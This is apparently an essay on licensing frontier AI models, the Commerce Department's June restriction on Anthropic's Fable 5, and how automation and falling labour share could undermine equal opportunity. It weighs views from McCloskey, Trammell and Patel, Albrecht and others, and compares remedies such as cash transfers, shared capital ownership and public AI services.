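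American law has a precedent for licensing things that may be speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could require a licence to show a film only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend any refusal and carried the burden of proof there. Courts haven't settled whether a model's weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

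If a law with a ten-day limit had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but by 22 June it would have had to show a judge its evidence and let Anthropic respond. Instead, the ban lasted until the end of June.

The licensing office should also have no role in buying AI, so that nobody can delay a company's model to win better terms for the Pentagon. The office should be able to demand a fix for the danger named in the law but not, for example, a change in how a model discusses the president. The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and possibly let Congress override a restriction. These rules only help if judges are willing to examine security claims, but the appeals court majority thought such claims deserved more deference.

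Officials can also put pressure on three labs more easily than on fifty. Competition from open-weight models would limit what a regulator could do, whether abusive or honest, because customers could switch from a blocked model to an open one a few months behind it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

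### What would settle the dispute

The most important missing evidence on market power is the size of the capability gap between the labs' private models, which evaluators inside each lab could measure. If the gap kept growing while prices stayed well above full cost, there would be a strong case for breaking up the leading company or making it share its compute. Ordinary antitrust law would probably be enough if different labs kept taking the lead.

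Evaluators could also record how long labs test each model before release, and whether they cut the tests short when a rival has just released a better model. If they do, competition is making AI more dangerous, and a rule that binds every lab would help. The case for licensing would be weaker if well-funded insurers, after seeing the labs' own test results, offered to cover very large AI losses cheaply.

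The dispute about state control depends on whether officials treat friendly and critical companies alike. Once officials have ruled on 20 or 30 models, researchers could compare how long companies waited for rulings on models with similar hacking scores. They can't do this while the framework and the scores are secret. If companies critical of the administration waited much longer, even people who favour licensing would have reason to move the power from the White House to an independent agency.

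## Equal opportunity when AI does most of the work

Competition between AI companies lowers the price of AI for all buyers, including employers deciding whether to hire a person. If AI outperforms people at most paid work, wages could fall far behind the rest of the economy even without monopoly or abuse of licensing. This threatens equal opportunity in particular, because both versions of it assume that people can earn something through talent and effort.

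Suppose AI has left a country with a few thousand human jobs that pay pocket money, while shareholders receive nearly all the income. Hiring is fair, so the country has formal equality of opportunity. Every child goes to an excellent school, and the jobs go to the most talented and willing whatever their class, so it also has what Rawls called fair equality of opportunity. But children will end up about as rich or poor as their parents, however talented or hardworking they are. Rawls would not have called this country just, because his separate principle for income allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Both versions of equal opportunity would still apply to seats in parliament or places in an orchestra, but they would have little effect on who lives well.

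### When one person owns the machines

An imaginary country has two citizens, who are equally talented and earn the same wage, but one of them also owns all the capital. National income is 100, and half of it is paid as wages, so the labour share is 50%. The worker receives 25, while the owner receives 25 in wages and 50 from capital, or 75 in total. AI then raises national income to 1,000 and cuts the labour share to 10%. Now the worker receives 50 and the owner 950. Both are richer, but the owner's income has risen from 3 times the worker's to 19 times.

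Effort also achieves less than it did. Doubling her wage would have brought the worker to two-thirds of the owner's income before the change, but afterwards it brings her to only about a tenth.

The ratio between their incomes is (2 − s)/s, where s is the labour share, so economic growth alone doesn't change it. A tax of about 22% on capital income, paid to the worker, would restore the ratio to 3. It would raise 200 and leave them with 250 and 750. The worker's income would be ten times what it was at the start, but four-fifths of it would come from a tax that voters might one day be unable to enforce.

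Whether the ratio matters depends on what she wants to buy. With 50 instead of 25, she can afford better food and medicine no matter how much the owner has. But she will do worse when the two of them compete to buy the same thing, such as the only house by the lake.

### Equality of permission

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey would not try to change the ratio. In *Equality of Permission* (2024), she compares life to a footrace in which the left wants everyone to finish together and moderates want everyone to start from the same line. She asks only that nobody stop anyone from running. In her view, anyone may open a department store, as the working-class Marshall Field did in Chicago, but other people don't have to pay for it.

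Her main argument is that an equal start is impossible. Unless a child born in South Sudan moved to Paris, no compensation would bring their opportunities close to those of a child born in France. She thinks that making up for every difference in health, looks, parents and intelligence would cost more than the whole world earns, and that the only alternative is to hold the lucky ones back. A legislature could, however, remove a barrier quickly. One of her examples is the law that stops Americans from buying cheaper prescription drugs abroad.

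This is a strong argument against perfect equality, but fair equality of opportunity is a less ambitious goal. Its aim is to remove the effects of class, not of every difference between people, and a government can reduce those effects without eliminating them. McCloskey herself allows that taxes might pay for poor children's elementary schooling, though she doubts that this does much to equalise incomes.

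Under full automation, people would still have permission to compete, but it would be worth less to them. McCloskey's examples of people who rose from humble beginnings include Michael Faraday, the bookbinder's apprentice whose discoveries made electric generators possible. Zuckerberg's essay uses the same example to argue that everyone can shape the future. Permission was enough for Faraday because no machine could do his experiments. A modern Faraday might be free to enter any field and still be outperformed by AI in all of them.

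AI also weakens one of McCloskey's objections to redistribution. She asks why anyone would work if other people's work funded a very generous basic income. That is a serious problem while the economy depends on human work, but if machines do nearly everything, little is lost when people stop working.

Her standard is still demanding in some ways. The Commerce Department directly violated equality of permission in June when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, because it excluded people by nationality regardless of their talent or wealth.

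### What has happened to wages and jobs so far

American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that total compensation, including benefits, also dropped that quarter, to just under half of gross domestic income. 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income.

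Most of the decline in the labour share of business output came before modern AI. The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). If two citizens earned equal wages and one owned all the capital, a fall from 66.2% to 52.7% would raise the ratio of their incomes from 2.0 to 2.8. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent surprising gains in productivity predate AI.

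Newer figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, while employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the rise in productivity could explain the slow hiring. But productivity growth fluctuates from quarter to quarter, and over the whole year it was 2.4%.

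In his July speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited a survey of corporate executives and a study of job postings, and concluded that there was little evidence of job losses from AI across the economy. He also cited a March study by Anthropic as some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. By November he saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

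Entry-level jobs matter to equal opportunity for more than their pay, because they let people without connections learn a trade and show what they can do. If law firms stopped hiring juniors because AI drafted the contracts, they would still want experienced lawyers for a while. Young people whose parents could support them through years of unpaid practice would have a large advantage in getting those jobs.

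### Must wages fall?

Economists disagree about what will happen to wages if AI becomes better than people at everything. One argument for optimism is comparative advantage, which is why a surgeon might employ a typist who types more slowly than she does. It applies to AI because computing power will always be limited, as Meta's essay points out. Suppose an hour of AI computing can produce either an invention worth $1,000 or ten market reports, and a person takes an hour to write one report. Each report the AI writes costs the company $100 in lost invention, so the company would pay a person up to $100 an hour to write reports instead. If better AI makes the invention worth $2,000, the company would pay up to $200. Human wages can therefore rise as AI becomes more superhuman, as Goldstein and Salib point out.

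This depends on companies having more valuable work to do than they have computing power to do it. If they built so many data centres that an extra hour of computing added only $5 worth of invention, a report would be worth 50 cents.

A high wage might also not be enough to live on, because AI competes with people for land and energy. If farmers could earn far more from a field by using it for solar panels to power AI than by growing wheat, they would grow wheat only if its price rose to match. Goldstein and Salib accept that their optimistic result reverses when AI is short of the same inputs that people need to survive.

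A second reason for optimism is that customers may prefer human workers. Someone who can get a perfect massage from a robot might still pay more for a human masseur, and this preference might grow as she gets richer. AI would also make other goods cheaper, so a growing share of spending could go to whatever only people can provide, which economists call the Baumol effect. People would then have jobs to compete for, so equal opportunity would matter again, although the competition might reward charm or fame more than anything a school can teach.

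Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know which of these forces will be strongest, but they think the argument that human labour will become irrelevant needs more careful economics than it has had. That is reasonable, but the possibility that wages will hold up doesn't remove the need for a plan in case they fall.

### The dispute over capital in the next century

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues at length about full automation, in which owners can keep adding machines without needing more workers. He and Patel predict that unless governments intervene, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when the transition happens, or to their heirs.

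Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which isn't used to produce chips or robots. Small savers also can't easily invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

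Small differences in returns add up. If one family has ten times another's wealth and earns 8% a year while the other earns 6%, and both reinvest everything, the richer family will have about 25 times as much after 50 years. Today a poor family can narrow the gap if a child has a well-paid career. Trammell and Patel expect that once AI does most of the work, a child's wealth will depend on how much her parents have and how much of it they pass on. The knowledge, habits and genes she gets from them would stop mattering, and social class would determine nearly all of her prospects.

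The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this treats an extreme case as the likely one. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that capital's share may rise a great deal but sees only two ways for it to reach 100%. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. The second requires that new machines always earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward people for saving. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn more than 33% a year, however many already exist. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also raises the return they must earn because they become obsolete sooner.

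Albrecht is probably right that labour's share of income need not reach zero. But he accepts that capital might take 70% or 80%, which would still be bad for fair equality of opportunity. If capital took 75%, the owner in the example would have seven times the worker's income.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 22% tax means that machines must earn 6.4% before tax. Owners stop building machines that earn less, and wages fall because workers have less equipment. In Albrecht's benchmark model, the worker eventually ends up poorer even if she receives all the tax revenue. The missing machines would have earned more than the 5% their owners required, and she loses the difference. The 22% tax in the example restores the old ratio without this loss only because the example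 assumes that national income stays at 1,000.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. Albrecht states his. The important one is that savers always want the same return, however rich they are, which he says isn't "a deep truth about the world". A billionaire with nothing else he wants to buy might keep investing at 4%, and then more of the tax would fall on him.

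Governments could instead tax land or consumption, as Albrecht notes the economist Basil Halperin has suggested. In the example, a 44% tax on all spending, shared equally between the two citizens, would also leave them with 250 and 750 if they spent everything they had. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax need not discourage saving. But an owner who reinvested his income would postpone the tax and keep accumulating capital, so his heirs would still start far ahead. Land can't be moved abroad, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, too little to pay for much redistribution.

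### Is cheap access enough?

Zuckerberg proposes to address unequal opportunity by giving everybody free or affordable AI. The best evidence for this approach is that AI often helps weaker workers most. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals did writing and analysis tasks with and without AI. With AI, they took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality, and those who had done worst on their own improved the most. The experiment shows that equal access can narrow gaps in what people can do, but not that employers will pay for work that AI has made easy.

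People also have to use the tools. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Price can't be the whole explanation, because good chatbots have free versions. A roofer may have less use for one than a lawyer does, and if AI mostly replaces workers, the roofer may be better off.

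The two citizens show how much wealth could matter in Meta's auction of extra computing power. In the untaxed economy, the worker might offer 5, a tenth of her income, for extra tutoring before an exam. The owner could outbid her with 9.5, 1% of his income, to improve a video of his dog. After the 22% tax, the same fractions of their incomes would be 25 and 7.5, so the worker would win. The auction is a sensible way to share computing power among people of similar wealth, but it doesn't make wealth more equal.

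Cheaper AI helps even less in contests where only relative advantage counts, such as competition for the few good jobs left. Suppose a person's chance of winning is proportional to the computing power she uses. If she has 1 unit and her rival has 9, her chance is 10%. If the price falls and both use ten times as much, her chance is still 10%. Guaranteeing everyone 8 units on top of their original amounts would instead raise it to about 35%. But the price cut helps her a great deal if she wants to learn French, where her rival's computing power doesn't matter.

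Differences between countries are larger still. In a Lowy Institute article replying to Zuckerberg, Singapore-based researchers Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue that access depends on reliable electricity, telecommunications, chips and digital skills, which are spread very unevenly across Southeast Asia. Singapore's government is among the world's best prepared for AI, while many of its neighbours lag behind. Even a model that is available everywhere can reflect the languages and priorities of the places where it was built. Singapore has developed its own family of models, SEA-LION, for the region's languages and cultures.

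Trajano and Luyt recall that Zuckerberg also appealed to access for everyone when he defended subsidised Facebook for developing countries in 2015. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. The precedent supports their demand for local safeguards, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without AI. A village with one overworked teacher could gain a lot from an imperfect AI tutor on a phone, even if the data centre was in another country.

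The bigger threat to poor countries is that they could stop catching up with rich ones, even if everyone had a perfect connection. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and employ underused workers to operate it. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop when machines no longer need workers. McCloskey's South Sudanese child could then have a free AI tutor and permission to compete, but still have no skill that anybody would pay for. Moving to Paris might also get harder, since rich countries often admit migrants for their labour.

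### Cash, shares, computing power or public services

Governments could respond in several ways, each protecting a different kind of opportunity. Taxpayers would have to fund all of them, so none counts as equality of permission.

| Remedy | Version of equal opportunity it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Fair equality, by narrowing the gap between parents | A later government can cut them |
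| Shared ownership of capital | Fair equality, by giving each child a stake | People can sell or lose their stake |
| Guaranteed computing power | Fair equality in contests that AI can help win | It is worth little to someone who can't use it well |
| Public AI tutors, lawyers and doctors | Fair equality for children, and formal equality in practice | The government decides what they will do |

Cash is the most flexible form of support because it lets people decide what they need. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand cash if AI displaces many workers, since the people who lose out would no longer be a small minority. Trammell and Patel say redistribution should be easier to justify when incomes are no longer a reward for hard work, as long as democracy lasts.

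Shared ownership would address the cause of the inequality more directly. If the worker in the example owned 22% of the country's capital, she would receive the same 250 without an annual tax. Rawls also wanted capital ownership to be widespread. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. They think this would be less of a deterrent to saving than other taxes on capital, partly because about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend.

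A family that spent its stake could never earn it back by working, so Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people can spend their stakes. Many liberals would find that intrusive. A public fund could instead hold the shares and pay everyone a dividend, but whoever ran the fund would gain a great deal of power over companies.

Guaranteed computing power has a similar problem. If people can sell their allowance, poor people will sell it to rich ones, and the allowance becomes a roundabout cash payment. If they can't, a pensioner who needs a new boiler has to take her share of national wealth as computing power she doesn't want. The allowance makes most sense for students and people starting businesses, who can use it to produce something more valuable.

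Public services could also help people enforce their right to formal equality. An applicant who thinks hiring software rejected her because of her race has a legal right to challenge the decision, but she may not be able to afford a lawyer. A free AI lawyer could tell her whether she has a case and help her bring it.

Schooling and first jobs still shape most people's prospects. So while wages are still about half of national income, public tutors and legal help probably do more for fair equality of opportunity than a small stake in the stock market would. Shared ownership becomes more important as wages become a smaller share of income. But these are all national remedies, and they would do nothing for South Sudan unless rich countries agreed to share with people who can't vote in their elections.

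### Evidence that could decide it

To separate AI's effect on wages from the older decline in labour's share, researchers could compare industries that adopt AI quickly with similar ones that adopt it slowly. They could also follow young people who fail to get a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. If most of them found work elsewhere at similar pay within a few years, the optimists' case would be much stronger.

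In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself. One sign would be a steady fall in the human labour needed to build a new data centre or robot factory. If returns on capital also stayed high as the number of machines grew, that would favour Trammell and Patel's view, but if returns fell or were wiped out by obsolescence, it would favour Albrecht's.

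To test whether access to AI equalises opportunity, a school system could randomly give some poor pupils a free AI tutor and others the best paid one, and run the test in several languages. Researchers should record both what the pupils learn and which of them get into selective universities. If pupils with the free tutor did nearly as well on both, Zuckerberg's promise would look much more credible. If both groups learned more but pupils with the paid tutor took most of the university places, the free tutor would have improved education without equalising opportunity.

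The most direct test of fair equality is to track what predicts people's incomes at 40. Today, both their own abilities and their parents' wealth do. If ability became a weaker predictor and parents' wealth a stronger one, talent and effort would be losing their value even if every employer hired fairly. McCloskey could accept this evidence and still oppose redistribution, because she objects to forcing some people to pay for other people's starting positions. But she would have to defend giving people permission to compete when hardly anyone could succeed without rich parents.
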